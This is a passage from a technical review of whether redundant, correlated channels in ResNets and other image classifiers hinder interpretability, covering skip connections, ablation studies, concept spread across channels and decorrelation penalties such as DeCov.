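He also checked whether these channels help the network recognise enlarged objects. Replacing their activations with constant averages impaired recognition of zoomed-in images, relative to ordinary ones, slightly more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels. The difference was consistent across five levels of zoom. This suggests that at least some mixing is useful, but not that mixed channels in general have a single meaning.

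It is only partly clear what determines whether the network copies or overwrites a channel. Longon found that channels that carry their input forward have smaller weights in the block's last convolution and batch normalisation, so the block adds little to them. When a block overwrites a channel, its contribution should become more negative as the input gets stronger, as in the example with −2. He found signs of this in block 3.1 but not in 1.1 or 2.1.

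### Redundancy across depth

Copying channels through a skip connection creates redundancy between layers, which is different from redundancy within a layer. If a block leaves all 64 of its channels unchanged, each input channel perfectly predicts the matching output channel. But if the 64 channels are uncorrelated with one another, there is no redundancy within either layer.

The same holds when the block adds something. Suppose F(x) is uncorrelated with the input and has a quarter of its variance. Ignoring the ReLU, the correlation between a channel before and after the block is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. This reveals nothing about the correlation between two different channels in the same layer, which depends on four terms:

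$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)+\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,F_j)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,x_j)+\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_j)$$

Decorrelating the channels of F(x) removes only the covariance between those channels. If two input channels are correlated, the skip connection still carries their covariance into the sum x + F(x).

The best-known evidence about redundancy across depth comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They begin by expanding the formula for a ResNet. With two blocks, the output is

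$$y_2 = x + F_1(x) + F_2\bigl(x + F_1(x)\bigr)$$

In a network with two residual blocks, a signal can go through both blocks, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. A plain network, which has no skip connections, has only one path, through every layer.

They then deleted blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, keeping the skip connections and not retraining. On CIFAR-10, removing a downsampling block modestly increased the error, while removing any other single block had no noticeable effect. With ten blocks removed, the error was still only around 20%. Swapping blocks also increased the error gradually. By contrast, deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved much like the smaller one, though its downsampling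 blocks mattered more.

This shows that a deep ResNet can do without most of its individual blocks, but not that the blocks duplicate one another. Each of 54 blocks might contribute something small and distinct that the classifier can work without. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the blocks are prunable but not necessarily redundant. The VGG result is also weaker evidence of a difference in redundancy than it seems. Deleting a VGG layer gives the next layer channels in an order it wasn't trained on, so the network would probably fail even if the deleted layer had contributed nothing new.

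The pattern of overwriting fits with this, since the downsampling blocks, where Longon found mostly overwriting, are also the ones whose removal does the most damage. Block 4.1 of ResNet-18 is puzzling because it seems to overwrite every channel even though it is an ordinary block. In its channels with the highest mix ratios, Longon found that the images preferred by the input and by the block had largely converged. For these channels, at least, "overwriting" may mean replacing a feature with a stronger version of itself.

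A network can also repeat a feature by rebuilding it rather than copying it. Park (2024), in *Residual Droppath*, trained a 32-layer network with a skip connection at every layer to separate two interleaved spirals. Some units had similar outputs in distant layers but different ones in between, so the network seems to have transformed a feature and later rebuilt it. This shows that such repetition can happen, but the network was small and fully connected, with two-dimensional inputs, so the result doesn't show that it is common in image classifiers.

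Redundancy across depth may be fairly harmless to someone interpreting the network. If channel 1660 detects tandem bicycles after one block and still does after the next, the same label fits both, and the shared channel number shows where to look. Chu and colleagues found it much harder to match features between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers of AlexNet, which has no skip connections. Few pairs of channels shared more than one of their top nine images. Channel numbers also don't help at stage boundaries in a ResNet, where a feature usually had several counterparts in the next stage that later diverged.

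### Do skip connections prevent duplicate channels?

Orhan and Pitkow (2017) argue in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* that skip connections reduce redundancy within a layer, although so far they have looked like a source of it.

If two units in a plain network have the same incoming weights, their activations are identical on every input, and the next layer depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Different outgoing weights with the same sum give the same output, so training gets no signal to choose between them. This is called an overlap singularity. Singularities also occur when a unit is always zero or when several units are linearly dependent. Orhan and Pitkow argue that learning slows near all three kinds, even if the network never reaches one exactly.

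A skip connection adds a different input to each unit, so even if $F_i$ and $F_j$ are identical, $x_i + F_i$ and $x_j + F_j$ differ as long as $x_i$ and $x_j$ do. For example, if $x_i$, $x_j$ and the shared $F$ are mutually uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the correlation between the two units is 1 without the skip connection and 0.5 with it.

In their first experiment, they compared three kinds of fully connected network with 20 hidden layers of 128 units, trained on CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into broader categories. One kind had no skip connections, one had them between adjacent layers, and one also had them between distant layers. To measure how close each network was to a singularity, they estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near-zero eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss is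 almost flat. Networks with more skip connections had a smaller share of near-zero eigenvalues and learned faster. These differences were clearest early in training and later showed signs of reversing slightly.

A second experiment used 100 plain networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The ten that trained worst had weight vectors that were more similar and units that were more linearly dependent than those of the ten that trained best. This links redundancy to slow training, but either could cause the other.

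The most convincing test varied the skip connections. An ordinary skip connection adds to each unit the value of the matching unit in the layer below. Orhan and Pitkow instead added a fixed combination of all the units in that layer. When the 128 combinations were mutually perpendicular, the networks trained slightly better than with ordinary skip connections. As more of the combinations became copies of one another, training got worse, even in a version of the test designed to rule out vanishing gradients, a common explanation for why deep networks are hard to train. So it seems to matter that skip connections give each unit something different.

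This test also separates two effects of skip connections, easier training and channels that can be traced across layers. If the skip path carried a dense mixture of units, unit 18 in one layer would no longer correspond to unit 18 in the next. Chu and colleagues relied on that correspondence to follow a tandem-bicycle channel. The network would train at least as well without it, so the benefit to training doesn't depend on channels being traceable.

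It is uncertain how far the argument applies to ResNets. The experiments used fully connected networks, and Orhan and Pitkow point out that convolutional networks have less of this symmetry because a layer has far fewer channels than units. Their main experiments also compare architectures by the flatness of the loss, not by the correlation between units. The argument also depends on the inputs on the skip path already being distinct. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ have a correlation of 0.8 and variance one, and the block adds independent signals that also have variance one, the sums still have a correlation of 0.4. Skip connections therefore prevent exact duplicates more reliably than they remove existing overlap. Safaai and colleagues found considerable overlap in ResNet-18, but they read the channels before the addition, so their figures don't show how the addition affects overlap.

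Orhan and Pitkow suggest that training methods that favour decorrelated activations may help in the same way, by keeping units distinct. They also suggest that some redundancy may improve generalisation once training has levelled off. Both suggestions concern learning, and neither implies that the resulting units are easier to name.

### Weakening the shortcut

In *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) criticize skip connections on different grounds, saying they inject "an echo of shallower representations into deeper layers". Deep layers that keep receiving fine detail from early ones may have less need or capacity to form abstract features. The paper later appeared at CVPR 2026 as *Residual Connections Harm Self-Supervised Abstract Feature Learning*.

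Their remedy is to multiply the shortcut by a factor that shrinks with depth:

$$x_{l+1} = \alpha_l x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \alpha_l = 1 - (1-\alpha_{\min})\frac{l}{L}$$

With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.6$, the factor falls steadily to 0.6 in the last of the network's $L = 12$ layers. Each layer has two shortcuts, and the factors multiply across all 24, so the original input reaches the end with about 0.2% of the weight it would otherwise have.

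They tested this on a masked autoencoder, which learns without labels by filling in the hidden parts of images. The accuracy of a linear probe, a single linear layer trained to classify ImageNet photographs from the frozen network's output, rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 27.4% to 63.9%. But when they retrained the whole network for classification, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.9%.

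The network was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no convolutional channels like a ResNet's. A linear probe also measures only how linearly separable the classes are, which doesn't require any single output to have a clear meaning. So the result is evidence that skip connections can make class information less accessible, but not that they make channels harder to interpret.

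The improvement depended on adding other skip connections, so the result also does not show that skip connections are bad in general. The added connections ran from the encoder, which produces the representation, to the decoder, which reconstructs the image, and they let fine detail bypass the encoder's deepest layers. Without them, probe accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 83.6% to 61.5%, below the standard model's 76.5%.

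The most interesting result for the decorrelation hypothesis concerns rank. Zhang and colleagues measured effective rank, which is the entropy of the representation's singular values after scaling them to sum to one:

$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i$$

The effective rank is log 4, or 1.39, when four directions are equally strong, and 0.17 when one accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each. The networks with the weakest skip connections tended to have lower effective rank and higher probe accuracy, though this relationship became less consistent later in training.

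The correlation between low effective rank and better features fits poorly with the idea that less redundancy means better features, because low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the representation. Whitening does the opposite by making all directions equally strong. However, the correlation doesn't show that low rank caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also say that their method doesn't carry over easily to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell images apart and training pushes the rank up. The best amount of redundancy may depend on the training task.

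### Are networks with skip connections harder to read?

The cleanest test of whether skip connections affect how readable features are would be to train the same network with and without them and have people interpret the channels of both. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, did the first half. They trained a 34-layer ResNet and an otherwise identical plain network on ImageNet, then examined the image patches that most strongly activated particular channels.

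In the ResNet, the same channel responded to similar patterns in different layers, which the paper attributes to the skip connections. In both networks, the preferred patches became more varied in higher layers, and those layers were harder to characterise. But the paper illustrates these findings with only a few channels and includes no human ratings of how interpretable the two networks were.

Kobayashi and Shouno also counted channels that were zero on every validation image after the first convolution and pooling. The ResNet had 13 and the plain network had 2. Adding random noise to all of these channels increased the ResNet's loss by 1.27 but hardly affected the plain network. They speculate that the ResNet reserves some channels for features that later blocks will add. That would explain the higher loss, since the skip connections would carry the noise into channels that later blocks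 use. If so, a channel that looks useless in one layer may be uninterpretable there only because no block has added a feature to it yet. The finding doesn't contradict Orhan and Pitkow's claim that skip connections keep units active, because no skip connection feeds into this first layer.

Human ratings of interpretability exist only for networks that differ in many ways besides skip connections. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared nine networks and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was also the only one without some form of skip connection. The others included three versions of ResNet-50, a wider ResNet, two vision transformers and DenseNet-201, which appends earlier channels to later ones instead of adding them. But most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant when participants saw natural photographs as examples.

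One can't conclude much about skip connections from this because the networks also differ in depth, width and training method. Some learned from 400 million captioned images rather than about a million labelled ones. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose channels differently, sampling only from the ends of the main modules in GoogLeNet but including convolutions and normalisation layers inside the blocks in the ResNets.

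A follow-up replaced the human participants with a program. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used the same two-image task. Their program compares each of the two new images with the strongly activating examples, $E^+$, and the weakly activating ones, $E^-$, using a model of how similar two images look to people. If s is the average similarity, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

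$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $q^+$ is the image that activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other one, α is a scaling constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. The unit's score is the average over 20 such tasks. Across individual units, it had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the human data. It also correctly predicted which previously untested units people would find easy or hard.

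Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet came first again. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The same trade-off appeared within a single ResNet-50, whose average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy improved. The skip connections were present throughout, so they can't explain the decline. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

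Accuracy is therefore another confound. Skip connections make deep networks more accurate, so a ResNet might score below a plain network only because it has learned more complex features. Width is also a confound, because wider layers tended to score higher. The researchers connect this to superposition, which wider layers need less. Casper and colleagues found that wider networks also have more redundant units. Together, these results suggest that extra redundancy need not make a layer harder to read, although layer width also tends to vary with depth.

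*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the rankings. It repeated the human task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the transformer ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. ResNet-50's original score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is more than 26 points above, so their order reverses. There is no such baseline for GoogLeNet, so its lead could also be partly an artefact. The automated score probably has the same weakness, because it also uses the weakly activating examples and is meant to reproduce the original human results.

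ResNets and vision transformers rank differently on other measures. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer concepts in a ResNet's second-to-last layer than in a vision transformer's, which they attribute to the ResNet's ReLUs. Both architectures have skip connections, so skip connections alone can't explain the difference.

Training can greatly affect how readable features are, even when the architecture barely changes. Colin and colleagues later compared six vision transformers, all with skip connections, by asking people to click where a feature would appear in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled images had a median score of 86, while DINOv2, a transformer of similar size trained without labels, scored 71. These scores are for features extracted by a separate model, not for individual channels, but the 15-point gap is far larger than most of the differences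 between architectures in the earlier human study.

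## How redundant channels obstruct interpretation, and when they do not

The first half of the decorrelation hypothesis is that redundancy makes a trained network hard to interpret. Redundancy could do this in four ways. Duplicate channels could make it arbitrary which of them gets credit for an output, and could hide the effect of removing one. A concept could spread over so many channels that none shows it clearly. Redundancy could also leave more channels to examine.

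### Dividing the credit between duplicates

Suppose two channels just before the classifier are exact copies. Both detect wheels, and both have an activation of a = 3 on a photograph of a bicycle. Their contribution to the network's score for "bicycle" is

$$w_1 a + w_2 a = (w_1 + w_2)\,a$$

When two channels always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the output. If the activation is 3 and the weights sum to 2, the channels together add 6, however the weights split that sum. A common way to assign credit to a single channel is to multiply its activation by its weight, so the credit each channel gets depends on the split even though the output does not.

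| Weights | Credit to each channel | Total with the first removed | Total with the second removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 and −3 | 15 and −9 | −9 | 15 |

Networks with these three pairs of weights would give the same output on every image. But someone studying only the second channel would conclude that wheels count in favour of a bicycle in the first network, make no difference in the second, and count against it in the third.

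How uneven the split is depends on training. If training adjusts only these two weights, plain gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step because the two activations are equal, so the gap between the weights stays at its random starting value. A penalty on squared weights, which researchers usually apply when they train ResNets, shrinks the gap towards zero, so the weights are more likely to end up as 1 and 1 than as 5 and −3.

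Real duplicates are seldom exact, which makes the split less arbitrary. For two similar channels, the contribution is

$$w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)(a_1+a_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(a_1-a_2)$$

If both channels have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of $a_1 + a_2$ is 3.8 and that of $a_1 - a_2$ is 0.2. The mean squared change in the output from changing the difference between the channels' weights is therefore only 1/19 of that from changing their sum by the same amount, so the data only weakly constrain how the total weight is split between the channels.

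Anyone who knows which channels are duplicates can easily fix this problem by adding up their credit, which totals 6 in every row of the table. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels also depends only on the sum of the weights, so exact duplicates do not change saliency maps based on this gradient. Correlation may still affect saliency maps in other cases.

### Removing a channel while its duplicate remains

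Now suppose that the network outputs "bicycle" as long as the two wheel channels add more than 2 to the score. With weights of 1 and 1, removing either channel leaves 3, so the output stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and changes the output. A researcher who removes one channel at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the inside of neural networks, counts redundant units as a hazard partly for this reason. It also describes a possible remedy, the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing a unit over different sets of other units that might already be missing. In the example with equal weights, removing one wheel channel has no effect while the other is present and the full effect once the other is gone, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. But the credit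 is still just as arbitrary, because with weights of 2 and 0 the first channel gets all of it.

Duplicates can also exaggerate the effect of a removal, as in Casper and colleagues' redundant but unprunable layer. If two duplicate channels have weights of 5 and −3 and together contribute 6, removing the first lowers the total to −9, a drop of 15. So the effect of removing a redundant channel can still be visible, as it was in the replacement tests on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2.

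Conversely, if removing a channel has little effect on overall accuracy, we also cannot safely infer that the channel has a duplicate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single channels from an AlexNet that classified photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only 0.14 points.

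For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the largest of 365 changes would be above zero even if the damage were random, and there were only 200 test images per class. However, the classes that lost the most accuracy tended to match the images that activated the channel, which random damage wouldn't produce.

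These results help explain an earlier finding that seemed to count against studying single channels. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured a channel's selectivity by how far its average activation for the class that activated it most exceeded its average for the other classes. In several networks, including a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing the more selective channels did less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage. Zhou and colleagues found the same for overall accuracy, but the more selective a channel was, the more its removal tended to hurt the worst-affected class. Removing a selective channel can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy simply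 because the channel matters for few classes.

Zhou and colleagues also removed channels in groups, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random channels had almost no effect. Several channels evidently support each class, but removing them can't show whether they are copies of one another or detect different parts of the scene.

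### A concept spread over several channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much of a concept a single channel captures. They used the labelled Broden images from *Network Dissection* and mostly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they compared two ways of marking where it appears in an image:

1. Take the channel whose strongest activations best overlap with the labelled regions in the training images.
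2. Learn one weight per channel, add up the weighted maps of strong activations from the whole layer, and mark the places where the total passes a threshold.

They scored both the combination and the best single channel on images not used for fitting. They also ran a classification version, which used the channels' average activations to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

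| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions were mostly concepts with too few examples to learn the weights well. In the last layer, the combination did worse on 133 concepts in the classification task, and 103 of those had at most 20 positive training examples.

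For some colours, the combination of channels did up to four times as well as the best single channel. In many images, the best single channel also failed to mark any part of the concept, often because none of its activations there passed the threshold. The usual practice of looking at the images that activate a channel most strongly hides these failures.

However, a combination didn't need many channels. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of channels from the last layer, performance on marking regions peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects, and 128 for colours. Classification needed more, with most categories levelling off by 50. For about 80% of concepts in the later layers, channels that scored well alone also tended to get larger weights in the combination. The best few individual channels for "dog" are therefore probably the main contributors,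 even if none of them marks dogs reliably alone.

But *Net2Vec* doesn't establish whether redundancy is the reason combinations of channels do better than single channels. Exact copies can't explain the improvement, because a weighted sum of them carries no more information than one copy alone. One possible explanation, which need not involve redundancy, is that the channels complement each other, for example if one responds to a dog's ears and another to its paws. Another is that the channels are redundant but noisy copies. Averaging m copies whose noise is independent divides the variance of the noise by m, so eight noisy dog detectors would do better together than one.

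Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation made single channels less selective for one class but increased the information each channel carried about the classes overall. Since batch normalisation is standard in ResNets, we should expect a typical ResNet channel to respond to several classes, even if no two channels are alike.

The converse problem is that one channel may serve many concepts. When Fong and Vedaldi listed the best channel for each concept, about 15% of the channels in the first layer were the best for at least 20 concepts each. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since there were 682 concepts with labelled regions and only 64 channels, or nearly 11 concepts per channel. Some of it is also easy to understand. For example, one channel in the last layer was active for sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to detect the torsos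 of grazing animals.

### More channels to look through

The most obvious problem with redundant channels is the extra work they create. In a layer of 2,048 channels, a researcher has 2,048 channels to label and about 2.1 million pairs to compare. If half of the channels were copies of the other half, the researcher would have only 1,024 distinct channels to label and about 520,000 pairs to compare.

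Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred channels related to dogs in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They labelled the channels automatically and grouped those with the same label, which reduces a hundred entries to one. Interpreting redundant channels therefore takes much less work now than when a person had to inspect every channel.

But grouping can discard useful distinctions. ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that has to tell them apart needs many channels that a person would label "dog". This ResNet-50 had trained for longer than an earlier version, and it had more dog channels partly because it made finer distinctions. Some responded to particular textures of fur. The earlier version used a channel for mop-like textures to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop, whereas the later one had a channel for the Komondor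 alone.

Räuker and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether deleting redundant channels makes a network easier to study, as it should if those channels are superfluous. One study found that the channels left after compression were more interpretable than before, but another applied *Network Dissection* to pruned networks and found no improvement. Having fewer channels or connections to examine doesn't guarantee that each remaining channel is clearer.

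### Families that look like duplicates

Some channels look redundant because they detect the same pattern in different orientations, sizes or colours. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes many such families in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). One family has ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. Other families vary in colour, and many channels in the middle layers come in mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left or right. Families that vary in size usually span several layers, with detectors for small circles in early layers and for large circles in later ones.

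A measure based on the content of channels' top images could easily rate the curve detectors as redundant, since those images all show curves. But a network that loses the detector for one orientation can't simply substitute the detector for the opposite one. To check that the channels belong to a family, one can rotate an image that activates one curve detector. The other detectors should then become active in turn, as they did in earlier experiments that Olah and colleagues describe.

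Families like this can make a network easier to understand. The connections between them follow the same pattern as the channels, so that

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

where $W_{a \to b}$ is the weight from channel a to channel b, and T applies the same rotation to both. For example, each curve detector in one layer excites the detector for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation. If both layers have ten evenly spaced detectors, there are 100 sets of weights between them, but they depend only on the angle between the two curves, so a researcher has to understand only ten. Olah and colleagues compare this to reading a computer program in which the same function appears again and again. Once a reader recognises the copies, the function only has to make sense once.

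Researchers first have to find the families, which can take a lot of work, and some families lack a member or include one with slightly different connections. Olah and colleagues also chose some of their examples because the weights were clean. Still, the ten curve detectors show that channels can be similar, numerous and easy to read. Detectors for neighbouring orientations probably also overlap in what activates them, and a training penalty on correlation would discourage that overlap.

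The same caution applies to objects, as in Dreyer and colleagues' example of the zebra and the striped fish. Calling such channels redundant requires first checking whether one can replace the other in the computation.

### Complex features are less redundant

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) found that more complicated features were less redundant in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If redundancy made features obscure, we might expect them to be more redundant. The researchers decomposed the activations of the network's second-to-last layer into 10,000 features, about five for every channel. Each feature was a direction across the channels, so the method allowed for superposition.

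They defined a feature's complexity by how late in the network it becomes available. At each of n layers, they measured how well a linear combination of the layer's activations predicts the feature. With the feature scaled to a variance of one, this is the share of its variance that the combination explains, $R^2_\ell$, and the complexity is

$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} R_\ell^2$$

A feature that is nine-tenths predictable from the activations at every layer has a complexity of 0.1. A feature that is perfectly predictable at the last of ten layers but unpredictable before that has a complexity of 0.9. The simple features included colours such as those of sky and grass, while whiskers and insects' legs were among the most complex. Simple features mostly passed along the skip connections with little change, whereas the blocks built up the complex ones step by step.

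To measure redundancy, Fel and colleagues hid 10%, 50% or 90% of a layer's channels and checked how much of the layer's similarity to the feature remained. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between images in one set of activations with those in another. If the alignment is 0.40 with all channels and 0.38, 0.30 and 0.10 with 10%, 50% and 90% of them hidden, the ratios to the full alignment are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.25, and the redundancy is their average, 0.65. The score is higher when many channels carry the feature than when only a few do. Complex features tended to have lower scores.

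This is evidence against a simple link between redundancy and difficulty of interpretation, since a patch of sky is about as easy to recognise as anything in the list. But complexity here means how much computation the network needs, not how hard a feature is for a person to recognise, and most people recognise whiskers immediately. The study also covers only one network, and it measures how widely a feature spreads across channels, not how strongly the channels correlate.

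Fel and colleagues also found that most complex features individually contributed little to the network's decisions, but accuracy dropped noticeably as they removed more of them. As with the bed channel, duplication does not explain why each of these features has a small effect on overall performance.

### Redundant or polysemantic

Redundancy is a relation between channels, whereas a single channel can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated features. Two identical channels that respond only to wheels are redundant, but each is easy to label. If a channel responds to both cats and car bonnets, any single label for it will be wrong or incomplete, even if no other channel duplicates it. Deleting one of the wheel channels would not change how easy it is to label the other one or the channel that responds to cats and car bonnets.

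Dreyer and colleagues scored the second-to-last layers of several networks trained on ImageNet for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy, using the measures described earlier. ResNet-101, which has 2,048 channels in that layer, was more redundant, while ResNet-18, which has 512, was more polysemantic. They suggest that a wide layer has room for redundant channels, while a narrow one forces several signals into the same channel. If so, reducing redundancy by making a layer narrower could make its channels harder to interpret.

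The comparison is suggestive, but the two networks also differ in depth and accuracy. The redundancy score also uses each channel's closest match among all the others, and a channel has 2,047 possible matches in ResNet-101 but only 511 in ResNet-18. Even if the channels' meanings were scattered at random, the closest of 2,047 would usually be more similar than the closest of 511. Some of the wider network's extra redundancy may therefore come from its larger number of possible matches.

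In a comparison that doesn't depend on width, Dreyer and colleagues also trained networks on a small part of ImageNet, either to tell animals from objects or to name the individual class. Within the same network designs, the harder task of naming the class generally made the channels less redundant and clearer, but also more polysemantic.

### Which parts of the claim hold

The claim that redundancy obstructs interpretation is most convincing when it concerns a channel's effect on the output. The division of credit among duplicate channels is arbitrary, and removing one channel at a time can make an important signal look unimportant. Both problems follow from simple arithmetic and affect researchers who treat channels as independent. They largely disappear once a researcher identifies the duplicates and studies them together, though this is harder in deep layers, where redundancy often involves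 many channels instead of a pair.

Redundancy also makes channels more work to label. How much more depends on whether they are true copies, members of a family, or detectors for similar things that the network needs to distinguish. There is good evidence that concepts are spread over several channels, but redundancy is only one possible reason for the spread.

The claim that redundant channels obstruct interpretation is weakest for the meaning of a single channel. A duplicate of a clear wheel detector is as easy to name as the original, and none of these studies shows that having correlated neighbours makes a channel respond to unrelated concepts.

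## Training methods that decorrelate channels

Researchers have tried three main ways to decorrelate channels during training. One is to penalise overlap between the channels' activations, another is to penalise similarity between the kernels that produce them, and the third is to insert a layer that removes the correlation by matrix algebra. The two kinds of penalty work the same way, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

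$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{penalty}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most of these methods were designed mainly to reduce overfitting, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. Few were meant to make networks easier to interpret.

### Penalising covariance between activations

The best-known activation penalty is DeCov, which Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, introduced. For each training batch, it works as follows:

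1. Record the activations of the chosen layer on every image in the batch.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.
3. Add up the squares of all the entries except those on the diagonal, and halve the total.

In symbols, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert C\rVert_F^2 - \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\right)$$

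where the squared Frobenius norm, $\lVert C\rVert_F^2$, is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The squared entries add up to 1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 3.28. Subtracting the diagonal leaves 1.28, and half of that is 0.64.

The gradient of the penalty determines how DeCov changes a channel's activation on a particular image n:

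$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DeCov}}}{\partial a_i(n)} \propto \sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}\,\bigl(a_j(n)-\mu_j\bigr)$$

Channel j therefore affects channel i only if the two are correlated and channel j is far from its average on that image. Cogswell and colleagues give the example of a channel that responds to cats' ears. On images without cats, this channel stays near its average and so has little effect on the other channels.

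One test of DeCov used a task in which it should help. A network had to name two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but the test images had no such pattern. DeCov raised accuracy on the right digit from 96.75% to 97.99%, while dropout raised it to 97.39%. DeCov also improved accuracy on the left digit, but by less.

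DeCov's results on photographs were mixed. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7% and reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 24.8 points to 9.1. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 38.5% to 40.3%, but dropout alone reached 43.6% and the two together 45.1%. When Cogswell and colleagues added DeCov to networks already trained with dropout, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

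None of these networks was a ResNet. Cogswell and colleagues applied the penalty mostly to fully connected layers near the output. In their one fully convolutional network, they applied it to each channel's average over the image. They also published pictures of the weights that a small network trained on digits learned with and without DeCov, but they didn't measure how interpretable those weights were.

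### The loophole of shrinking activations

If we halve both activations in the two-channel example, every covariance falls to a quarter of its value. The covariance between the channels drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and the penalty, which is its square, drops from 0.64 to 0.04. But the correlation is still 0.8, so the channels are as redundant as before. The next layer can double its weights and produce the same output. If batch normalisation follows the penalised layer, the next layer's weights don't need to change, because the standardisation undoes the shrinking.

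Cogswell and colleagues note that setting all the weights to zero would minimise the DeCov penalty, though the classification loss rules out that extreme. They also tested whether an ordinary penalty on large weights could match DeCov. On CIFAR-10, the best such penalty reached only 75.3% accuracy, so DeCov's benefit doesn't seem to come from smaller weights alone. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall in covariance came from lower correlation and how much from smaller activations.

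Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023), in *WLD-Reg*, criticise DeCov for this loophole and propose a different measure of overlap. For two channels i and j and N images, their similarity is

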